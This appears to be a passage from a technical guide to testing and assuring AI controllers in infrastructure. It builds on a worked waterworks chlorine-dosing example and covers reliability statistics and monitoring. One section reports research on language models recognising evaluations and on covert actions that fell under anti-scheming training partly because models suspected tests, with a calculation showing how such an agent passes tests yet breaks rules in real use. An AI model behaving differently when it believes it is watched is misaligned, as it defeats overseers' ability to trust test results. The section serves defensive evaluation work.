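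| Average accuracy | | 99.4 per cent | 98.0 per cent |

Controller A has the better average but is much more dangerous. If each of the ten hours came on a different day, controller A would produce ten dangerous demands, while the claim allows only one. Even with a limiter that meets its target, an overdose would occur on average about every 11 years instead of every 114. If a dry, cold winter made this kind of water five times as common, controller A's dangerous demands would rise fivefold, but its average would fall only to 99.0 per cent.

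The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training usually achieves a low overall error rate by accepting worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones. The report contrasts the 97.0 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of one in a billion that engineers often require of a safety-critical system. Mislabelling a photograph isn't always dangerous, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. The report concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so the surrounding system has to make up the difference.

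It recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and requiring a stated level of performance in each. At the works, cold, slow and very dirty water would be one scenario with its own pass mark, and good dosing in May could not make up for failing it.

He and Schumann found that average performance could be misleading when they simulated dirt on the camera lens. One network performed better overall, but it could not track the runway when dirt was in certain positions. The other was worse on average but much less sensitive to the dirt. They proposed switching to the second network whenever dirt appeared in one of those positions.

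### Test data and the AMLAS method

Replaying old records proves little if the AI controller learned from the same records. Splitting them at random into training and test data doesn't solve this, because the water at 10:01 is almost identical to the water at 10:00, and the two minutes may land on opposite sides of the split. It is better to keep whole seasons, including at least one flood, out of the training data and use them for the test.

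*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a University of York method that makes this separation part of the safety case. The method divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument, supported by evidence from that stage. If verification fails, developers go back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data.

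Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe three sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and compare candidate models on the second. Independent testers collect the third, the verification data, to find failures, and the developers do not get access to it. Training data should represent all conditions in a balanced way, but verification data should contain a larger share of difficult cases than real life does. For a system that reads road signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest combining fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians, also requires verification data that has not influenced training in any way.

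Paterson and colleagues also suggest adding fog to the images until the model fails, then comparing that point with the worst fog expected in service. The waterworks could run the same test by raising turbidity. The owner has some margin if the AI controller's doses become unsafe only at twice the highest turbidity on record, but if that happens at 5 per cent above the record, the next big flood could make the doses unsafe.

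*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS for controllers that learn by trial and error. In its example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal on at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on no more than 10 per cent of missions. An independent team ran 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle.

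| | Required | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | No more than 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general test and failed the targeted one, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans. The vehicle fell only six successful missions short out of 250, which could be chance, but the extra time in unsafe zones is a bigger change. The pass on the general test also needs checking, because the requirement limits the time on each mission, while the result is an average over missions. An average of 15.5 is compatible with many missions well over 20.

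AMLAS gives developers a structure for their evidence, but someone still has to choose the pass marks and think of the difficult cases. Its original form is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. Paterson and colleagues say large language models are not their main concern.

### Checking the simulator against the plant

A simulator can create floods repeatedly without hurting anyone, but the results apply to the works only if the simulated water behaves like the real water. Imrie and colleagues list what a simulator needs for training, and their list is also useful for testing. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating conditions, and give the AI controller inputs like those it will receive in service. A simulator with noise-free sensor signals does not meet the last requirement, even if its equations for the water are exact.

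An engineer can check the simulator's dynamics by feeding it a year of recorded flows and doses and comparing its predicted chlorine with the measurements. The year should be one that nobody used to tune the simulator. She should set the permitted error in advance and check it separately for each scenario, because a simulator that is off by 0.1 milligrams per litre on average might be off by 0.8 in a flood.

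Recorded data may not show how quickly the plant responds, because a conventional controller changes the dose gently. To measure the response, the engineer can run a step test, raising the dose from 2.0 to 2.2 milligrams per litre, which is harmless, while the backup controller is running the plant. Suppose the probe takes 2 minutes to register the change, but the simulator and the limiter's threshold of 4.4 were both based on an immediate reading. With chlorine rising by 0.2 a minute, the threshold would have to drop to 5 − 0.2 × (3 + 2) = 4.0, unless the works fits a faster probe.

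The simulator matters most near the harmful level, where the works has the fewest records because its staff have spent years avoiding it. Engineers can collect some of the missing data from a small test loop of pipe whose water nobody drinks. They should also run the simulator with a range of delays, mixing rates and decay rates, because a controller that is safe only at the best estimate of each could be unsafe if those estimates are slightly wrong.

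### Injecting faults into the real controllers

In the third stage, which engineers call hardware-in-the-loop testing, the actual AI controller, limiter and backup controller exchange signals with a simulated plant. *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes a project building such a testbed for AI in local power grids. At the works, this stage can show that the AI controller sends values in grams to a pump that reads them as milligrams, or that the limiter's computer takes 40 seconds to do a calculation that took one second on a developer's laptop.

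The simulation is also the best place to cause failures deliberately. An engineer can test the limiter without waiting for the AI controller to make a mistake. She replaces the controller's output with a command for full pump output at the lowest flow, and checks that the simulated chlorine stays below 5. Then she repeats the test with faults.

| Fault | How the engineer causes it | Required response |
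|---|---|---|
| The AI controller's probe reads low | She puts the real probe in a weak chlorine solution | The limiter, using its own probe, hands over in time |
| The limiter's probe freezes | She holds its signal constant while the simulated chlorine rises | The limiter detects the frozen signal and hands over |
| Messages arrive late | She delays the flow readings by 5 minutes, then halves the flow | The limiter rejects the old readings and hands over |
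| The limiter loses power | She unplugs it | Dosing passes to the backup controller and an alarm sounds |
| The handover fails | She disconnects the backup controller from the pump, then triggers a handover | An alarm sounds and staff make the water safe by hand |

Silent faults deserve the most attention, because if the limiter stops working without an alarm, the works looks normal until the next dangerous demand, which may be a year away. The engineer should also test some faults in pairs, such as a probe reading low during a communications failure, because an ageing cabinet or a flooded duct can cause both.

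These tests are evidence for the claim that the limiter fails on no more than 1 demand in 100, though the number of tests needed to support that figure is calculated separately. The tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of. Repeating one easy test 300 times would provide very little evidence about the other faults in the table.

### What shadow operation cannot show

In shadow operation, the AI controller reads live data and proposes doses while the backup controller runs the works. Staff can divide each proposed dose by the flow to calculate the chlorine concentration it would have added to the water. But they cannot see what would have happened next, because the next chlorine reading results from the backup's dose.

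Suppose the target is 2 milligrams per litre and the AI controller overreacts, changing the dose by two and a half times the gap between the reading and the target. For simplicity, each change takes full effect before the next reading. During shadow operation, the backup holds the chlorine between 1.8 and 2.2, so the AI controller proposes doses between 1.7 and 2.3. These proposals fluctuate slightly but are all safe, and they could stay within that range for a year.

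Once the AI controller is in charge, it has to respond to its own overreactions. Starting from 1.8, the chlorine level goes:

1.8 → 2.3 → 1.55 → 2.68 → 0.99 → 3.52 → 0 → 5.0

The water gets no disinfectant after six changes, and without the limiter it would reach the harmful level on the seventh. Shadow operation of any length would miss this because the backup keeps correcting the errors that the AI controller would have made worse. A simulator that models the response correctly would reveal it within minutes.

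A sound controller can also look faulty. If it aims for a chlorine level of 2.0 and the backup holds the water at 1.9, it may propose a little more chlorine every minute because its proposals never affect the readings. The increases might stop once the controller was actually dosing. To tell the two cases apart, engineers can send live river data to a simulator and let the AI controller dose the simulated water in parallel with the real works.

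Shadow operation is still worth doing because it is the first test of the AI controller on river conditions that nobody selected, and the first check on whether live data arrive complete and on time.

### A trial with a person approving each dose

In the limited trial, the AI controller doses real water, with the limiter active and a person approving each dose. If the controller sets the dose every minute, it makes 1,440 decisions a day, too many for a person to review properly. The works could have it propose a dose every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, but the trial would then test a slower system than the one the owner plans to use. The faster version would still need its own evidence from the earlier stages.

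After three weeks of sensible proposals, an operator may also start approving them without reading them. Trainers can check for this by occasionally inserting a bad proposal that is blocked from reaching the pump. If operators approve 3 out of 20 such proposals, their review protects the trial less than it appears to, and the trial should stop until they catch more of them.

If a person can refuse the AI controller's doses during a trial, a trial without an overdose is evidence about the controller and the person together. The owner should therefore record every refusal and count any refused dose that would have been harmful as a dangerous demand, because nobody will be there to refuse it once the controller runs without supervision.

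### Inputs unlike the training data

Test results apply only to conditions like those tested, so many designs add a detector for inputs unlike the training data, often called out-of-distribution inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review such methods as part of a safety case. At the works, a simple detector could compare each set of readings with the nearest examples in the training data. It could flag water that is cold, slow-moving and very dirty at once, a combination that separate range checks would miss, and switch dosing to the backup controller.

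Engineers can test the detector by training it and the AI controller without flood data, then checking whether the detector flags floods. They also have to count false alarms, because a detector that flags 1 per cent of ordinary minutes raises about 14 false alarms a day.

The National Academies warn that detectors based on deep learning can miss novelty in features that did not vary during training, because nothing in the training led the network to learn them. Detectors can also miss changes that their sensors do not measure. If a farm spill puts ammonia in the river, the ammonia will react with the chlorine, but a detector that receives only temperature, flow and turbidity cannot detect it. The committee also points out that testing with known novelties is informative only if future ones resemble them, which nobody can check before deployment. A good detector score therefore does not justify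 weakening the limiter.

### What the Mjölnir testbed measures

In April 2026, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed to test AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and run attacks against it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs during failures or compromises. A utility can use the results to compare competing products under the same attacks.

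Testing a system against attacks is valuable because normal tests can miss vulnerabilities. Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues report in *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability of Deep Learning* that deep-learning forecasts of electricity demand are fairly accurate in normal circumstances but highly vulnerable to stealthy attacks.

Mjölnir tests an uploaded model, while a safety claim covers a whole system at a particular site. The department does not describe measuring how often a hazard would occur at a particular plant, whether that plant's limiter would act, or whether its operators could take over in time. A vendor who cites a good Mjölnir result has evidence that one component resists the attacks in the test, but the utility still needs evidence on those three points.

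Large language models and AI agents need a different kind of test, because their behaviour also depends on their instructions, prompts and tools. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir announced in July. Users can change one of these components at a time and measure the effect, or make a task progressively harder until the model fails. For example, a utility considering an agent to help with grid maintenance could test whether rewording an instruction makes the agent less reliable.

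### Models that recognise a test

Some general-purpose models can recognise that they are in a test, which is a further problem for a utility that plans to give a language-model agent access to its systems. The problem does not arise with the AI controller at the works or a small fixed model that forecasts demand, because such models turn readings into numbers and cannot infer why they are being run.

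In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The human baseline was 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for testing agents because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use.

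Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Both studies used models from 2025, so their figures should not be applied to newer ones.

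A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 80 per cent of tests and never breaks its rules in those, but breaks them in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. It will break the rules in only 1 per cent of tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 of them without a violation, compared with 0.6 per cent if it recognised none.

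Testers can make a test harder for the agent to recognise by using real work orders, realistic system names and tasks of ordinary length. They can also check whether its behaviour changes when they remove obvious signs of a test. These steps don't prove that the agent mistook the test for real work, so the utility should put more weight on tests that don't depend on the agent's behaviour. For example, an engineer can log in with the agent's account and try to open a breaker or change a limiter's settings. If the command goes through, the barrier meant to block it has failed, regardless of what the agent did in its own tests.

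## Calculating how much failure-free operation is enough

Suppose the waterworks runs for a year without an overdose. The owner would expect this if overdoses came once in 114 years. But a works that overdoses every two years on average also has a 61 per cent chance of a year without one, so the result is only weak evidence for the lower rate. A run without overdoses supports the claim only if it is so long that luck is an unlikely explanation.

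### The zero-failure rule

Suppose failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, then gives the chance of seeing none in T hours:

P(no failures) = e^(−rT)

For 95 per cent confidence, a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit, r, should have only a 5 per cent chance of operating for time T without failure. A system with a higher failure rate would have an even smaller chance. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, so the required time is about 3/r.

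The limiter responds to demands, so we count its evidence in demands instead of hours. If it fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance of n correct responses in a row is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 100, this chance first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299.

| Requirement | Evidence with no failures | At one works | At ten works |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one overdose per million hours | About 3 million hours | 342 years | 34 years |
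| At most one dangerous demand per 10,000 hours from the AI controller | About 30,000 hours | 3.4 years | 125 days |
| At most one limiter failure per 100 demands | 299 correct responses in a row | Test bench | Test bench |

Nobody can run the plant long enough to demonstrate the first row, but the other two are feasible. Crediting the limiter cuts the required operating time a hundredfold, provided the limiter fails independently of the AI controller.

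The 299 demands have to be representative, with a mix of faults similar to the mix the limiter would face in service. Suppose one dangerous demand in ten involves a frozen probe, the limiter always fails on those, and the tests leave them out. The limiter could then pass all 299 tests and still fail on 10 per cent of real demands.

A supplier also needs a controller whose rate of dangerous demands is well below the permitted rate, because a controller that meets the limit can still fail the test by chance. An AI controller with half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 hours without a dangerous demand. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74 per cent.

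### After a failure

The claim can still be supported after one failure, but it requires more operation. If m is the number of failures expected when the failure rate equals the claimed limit, the chance of seeing no more than one is e^(−m) × (1 + m). This drops to 5 per cent at m = 4.74. For no more than two failures, the chance drops to 5 per cent at m = 6.30.

| Failures seen | Multiplier | Hours for the AI controller | Demands for the limiter |
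|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 | 299 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 | 473 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 | 628 |

The owner has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose she plans for 30,000 hours with no dangerous demands, sees one, extends the test to 47,400 hours, sees another, and extends it again to 63,000. A controller exactly at the limit would pass under this procedure about 9.4 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 5 per cent.

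The multipliers also assume that nobody fixes the fault. A repaired controller is a new version, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure from it. For a safety system, it is usually sensible to make the repair and restart the count of failure-free operation.

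### Combining the two results

A method with 95 per cent confidence can give a wrong limit up to 5 per cent of the time. The owner uses it once for the AI controller and once for the limiter. The two errors need not happen together, so at least one limit could be wrong up to 10 per cent of the time, which guarantees only 90 per cent confidence that both are right. An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence for the pair can ask for 97.5 per cent for each, which takes about 36,900 failure-free hours and 368 correct responses.

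The overdose target is easier to meet, because a strong limiter can offset a weak controller. A system that only just misses the target is most likely to pass both tests when each part is exactly at its own limit, and even then the chance is only 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400.

This calculation assumes that the AI controller and the limiter fail independently, which they do not if they share a probe. Suppose a fault in the shared probe causes an overdose once in 100,000 hours. The AI controller would have a 74 per cent chance of running for 30,000 hours without encountering the fault, and the limiter's bench tests may not include it. The owner would then claim one overdose every 114 years when the true rate was at least one every 11 years.

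To rule this out by operation alone, she would have to show that joint failures happen less than once in a million hours, which would again take 3 million hours without one. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the wiring checks and fault tests.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low rates

Aircraft designers face much stricter targets than the waterworks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

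Debugging does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as debugging continues because programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total test time rose almost twelvefold.

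Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions don't fail independently, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

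Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately can still make mistakes that cause failures on the same inputs. Very dirty, cold water might be such an input for the treatment works, which is a good reason to base the limiter on a direct chlorine reading instead of a second learned controller.

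Littlewood and Strigini also put the limits of a clean run in terms of what happens next. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they give this formula:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

Here T is the length of the clean run so far. After 30,000 clean hours, there is a 75 per cent chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean, and a 50 per cent chance that the next 30,000 will be. An engineer would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have a 50 per cent chance of a billion more.

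Road vehicles have a less extreme target, but the calculations are still discouraging. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as a benchmark and assumed a fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| What the fleet would have to show | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the benchmark, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
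| The death rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20 per cent below the benchmark, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | About 500 years |
| An injury rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody is hurt in the test | 3.9 million | 2 months |

The first row applies the zero-failure rule to miles. The third row requires 40 times as many miles because the two rates it compares are close together. The last row shows that the difficulty comes from the rarity of the event, since injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Robotaxi fleets such as Waymo's have since grown well past 100 cars, which reduces the time needed but doesn't change the mileage.

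These authors all saw some value in testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for SIL 4, although the standard also says that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to meet an extreme target. They point to British nuclear guidelines of the time, which did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The waterworks follows the same strategy and requires only that its limiter fail on no more than 1 in 100 demands.

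### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before the AI controller runs the works, engineers analyse its hazards and test it in simulation, but the zero-failure rule does not use that evidence. Bayesian inference can include it. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

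An assessor of the AI controller would go through it like this.

1. **State a partial belief.** From the design evidence, she is 80 per cent confident that the controller produces at most one dangerous demand per 100,000 hours, ten times better than the limit. She makes no statement about the remaining 20 per cent.
2. **Find the worst prior that fits.** It puts the whole 80 per cent at exactly one per 100,000 hours, the worst rate her statement allows. It puts the other 20 per cent just above one per 10,000 hours, where the controller breaks the claim but is hardest to catch.
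3. **Weigh each part by the operating record.** A clean run of 10,000 hours has a probability of e^(−0.1) at the lower rate and e^(−1) at the higher one. The weights become 0.80 × 0.905 = 0.724 and 0.20 × 0.368 = 0.074.
4. **Work out the new confidence.** The share that meets the claim is 0.724 / (0.724 + 0.074), or about 91 per cent.

Her confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 17,300 clean hours, just under two years at one works instead of 3.4. This 95 per cent is a degree of belief about the controller, whereas the 95 per cent in the zero-failure rule describes how often a bad system would pass the test. The two can differ widely, because the first depends on where the assessor starts:

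| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one per 100,000 hours | Clean hours needed to reach 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 32,700 |
| 80 per cent | 17,300 |
| 90 per cent | 8,300 |
| 95 per cent | None |

The last row shows why critics distrust the prior. An assessor who starts out optimistic enough doesn't need any operating evidence. Littlewood and Strigini, who prefer Bayesian methods, insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and they doubt that a development method alone can supply one. They calculate that if an assessor starts with no opinion and a method has succeeded on all n earlier products, its chance of succeeding on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three earlier controllers from the same supplier would therefore justify 80 per cent, provided that all three met the rate of one failure per 100,000 hours. But showing that by the zero-failure rule would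 take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation for each controller.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most conservative prior depends on the claim, the evidence and the statistical model. The most conservative prior for a limit on the failure rate may not be the most conservative for the chance of a year without failures, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim. Most versions of the calculation also assume that each demand is independent of the last. Salako and Muhammad report earlier findings that small departures from this assumption can make a significant difference.

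*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that additional failure-free runs can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence when the prior evidence is weak and the runs may be correlated. The assessor can interpret the successes as evidence that the system is not quite good enough.

The method is most useful when the assessor publishes her prior and shows how the answer changes with it. For the works, a sceptic who starts at 50 per cent wants nearly four times as many hours as an optimist who starts at 90 per cent, and publishing the priors lets both see what they disagree about. The method can also guide a gradual introduction. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that limits early use and predicts only a short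 period ahead. The prediction becomes stronger as clean operation accumulates. A water company could start with one works that holds its treated water in a tank and add others later.

### Which hours count

An hour of operation counts towards the claim only if it is evidence about the system the owner intends to run. The first condition is that it comes from the same version. If the supplier retrains the AI controller every three months, even ten works collect only 21,900 hours on each version, which is short of the 30,000 needed. Koopman (2025), a specialist in self-driving cars, makes the same objection to mileage in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a comment on the RAND calculation, because each update may invalidate earlier experience. To count hours from an earlier version, a supplier has to show that the change could not affect the dose, which is easier for a new screen layout than for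 a retrained network.

The hours must also include the conditions that matter, in about the proportions the works will encounter. Running ten works for 125 days gives 30,000 hours but covers only one season. If the trial runs from May to September, it includes no cold, slow and very dirty water. If all ten works draw on one river, a single flood reaches all of them, and ten records of it are much weaker evidence than records of ten floods. The owner should therefore run the trial for at least a year, even if the formula allows less.

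Evidence from easier or harder conditions may still deserve partial credit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the habit of either counting old evidence in full or discarding it. In its hypothetical example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The example doesn't support a move from summer to winter, and it keeps the car's software fixed.

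A simulator that runs each minute of dosing in a tenth of a second covers 3 million hours in about seven months. Butler and Finelli recognise that fast testing of a slow system can, in principle, demonstrate very low failure rates. But simulated hours are not enough, because they don't test the AI controller against anything the simulator leaves out. Hours in shadow operation are not enough either, because the controller's doses never reach the water.

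A clean record is also worthless if nobody would have noticed a failure. If staff detect only half of all dangerous failures, 30,000 hours without a report support a limit of one per 5,000 hours, and the owner needs 60,000 hours to support the original claim of one per 10,000. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 per cent of road injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported, so the human crash rate used as a benchmark is also uncertain.

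Deciding what to count can be hard after a protection has acted. When the limiter hands over and the chlorine level stays safe, the AI controller may have been about to cause an overdose, or the limiter may have acted needlessly. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that it needed to brake. Engineers have to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the accuracy of that reconstruction depends on their model.

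The works should therefore log every reading and proposed dose, count a doubtful handover as a dangerous demand, and record whether each limiter error was a missed demand or a needless handover. Salako and Muhammad found that logs without such detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Ten works and an eleventh

Pooling sites is the only practical way to collect 30,000 hours quickly, but it assumes that the sites face the same hazards. Suppose ten works run the same AI controller for a year without a dangerous demand. Their 87,600 hours support an upper limit of one dangerous demand per 29,000 hours, almost three times better than the claim requires. If the supplier then offers the controller to an eleventh works, that limit applies there only if the new works faces the same hazards as the first ten.

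At the eleventh works, unlike the others, an electricity-saving program like the one described earlier controls the intake pumps. Four times a year it cuts the flow so suddenly that the AI controller would overdose the water unless the limiter acted. That is one dangerous demand every 2,190 hours, more than four times the permitted rate. Even if the limiter meets its target, an overdose will occur about every 25 years instead of every 114.

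Pooled figures can hide the problem even after it appears. Suppose the eleventh works also runs for a year and fails on all four of its dangerous demands, while the others have no failures. The supplier now has four failures in 96,360 hours. The Poisson multiplier for four failures is 9.15, so the pooled record supports an upper limit of one failure per 10,500 hours at 95 per cent confidence. The fleet passes, although one works fails badly and the people who drink its water bear nearly all the risk.

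So the owner should examine each site's results separately as well as together. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a forecast from past products fails if the new one does not belong to the same population, and they know of no convincing way to measure how similar software products are. Even if the eleventh site does belong to the same population, their formula for a run of successes gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of being as good as the first ten.

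The owner of the eleventh works can compare sites on features that affect chlorine, such as the water source, flow range, pipework, probes and whatever controls the pumps. The supplier's operating hours can serve as evidence for the features that match, but each difference needs its own evidence. In this case, an engineer could find the pump program by asking who else can change the flow, then test a sudden drop in flow on the simulator. Waiting for operation to reveal the hazard is a poor substitute, because there is a 37 per cent chance that the program would not cause any dangerous demands in the first three months.

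## Monitoring the system in service and after updates

A trial without failures is evidence only about the works as it was at the time. Rivers change, probes wear out and suppliers send new software, so an AI controller that produced few dangerous demands in its first year may produce many in its third. The owner needs good records to notice this in time. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise infrastructure owners to log the inputs and outputs of every AI component, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines.

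The basic figure at the waterworks is the number of hours the AI controller is in control. The other measures also need a denominator.

| What the works records | What to divide it by | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the operating conditions | Hours of readings | The river has changed, or a sensor is faulty |
| Safety limiter activations | Hours with the AI controller in control | The controller is getting worse, or the limiter is acting needlessly |
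| Operator overrides | Hours in control with an operator on shift | Staff have seen bad doses, or have lost trust in the system |
| Disagreements between probes | Hours with both probes working | One of the probes is fouling |
| Hours on the backup controller | Hours the works was running | Handovers are more frequent, or engineers take longer to find the causes |

Suppose one works has six limiter activations in 8,000 hours and another has three in 1,000. The second has fewer activations but four times the rate. The rate can also mislead. If staff switch to the backup controller whenever the river floods, the rate will fall because the AI controller no longer runs in its hardest conditions. The works should therefore keep separate totals for each scenario, such as cold, slow and very dirty water.

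### When few activations are bad news

A low activation rate can mean that the AI controller is working well or that the limiter cannot detect the controller's mistakes. Suppose the limiter's probe fouls and reads 1 milligram per litre low. The limiter still acts at a reading of 4.4, but the water then contains 5.4 milligrams per litre, which is above the harmful level. The limiter activates less often, so the monthly report shows an improvement.

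The works can tell the two cases apart by recording the highest chlorine level each day with a probe that the limiter does not use. If the peaks stay around 2.5, the AI controller is probably working well. If a peak reaches 4.6 and the limiter did nothing, something is wrong with the limiter or one of the probes. A technician can also put the limiter's probe in a solution of 4.6 milligrams per litre each month and check that the backup takes over. Across ten works, this gives 120 test demands a year, though they all test the same kind of fault.

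### An alarm rule for ten waterworks

Even a fleet that meets its claim will have some dangerous demands, so the owner needs a rule for deciding how many are too many. Ten works with the AI controller always in control accumulate 7,300 hours in a 730-hour month. At one dangerous demand per 10,000 hours, they should produce 0.73 a month on average. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of three or more:

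1 − e^(−0.73) × (1 + 0.73 + 0.73²/2) = 0.038

An alarm set at three therefore has a 3.8 per cent chance of sounding in any month even if the fleet is exactly at its permitted rate. Over twelve monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.962^12, or about 37 per cent. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem.

| Dangerous demands in a month that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average wait for an alarm if the true rate triples |
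|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 89 per cent | 1.6 months |
| 3 or more | 37 per cent | 2.7 months |
| 4 or more | 8 per cent | 5.6 months |

A better controller makes this choice easier. If dangerous demands occur at half the permitted rate, the alarm at three has only a 7 per cent chance of sounding in a year. The calculation assumes that dangerous demands at different works are independent. If several works draw on the same river, one flood can cause three dangerous demands in a night, so alarms may be more frequent than in the table.

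The monthly rule can miss a smaller but persistent rise. Two dangerous demands a month would never trigger it, but they add up to 12 in six months, compared with an average of 4.4 at the permitted rate. The chance of 12 or more at that rate is about 1 in 500. A second alarm, for nine or more in six months, would detect this but would also add some false alarms.

### When to return to the backup controller

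CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control. After a single dangerous demand at one of the waterworks, the backup already stays in control there until an engineer has found the cause. Three dangerous demands across the ten works could trigger an alarm that switches them all to the backup until engineers have ruled out a shared cause, such as a bad update. A single harmful overdose should switch all ten immediately, because at the claimed rate they would together have only about one every 11 years.

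The right threshold depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Suppose running all ten works on their backups for a week costs £3,000 in extra chemicals. Raising the threshold from three to four would save about £1,100 a year by reducing false alarms. But if the rate of dangerous demands tripled, the longer wait would add about a 6 per cent chance of an overdose. Most owners would accept the extra false alarms to avoid that risk. The choice is harder for a grid company whose backup can carry less power, because switching to it could leave customers without electricity.

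### Detecting drift

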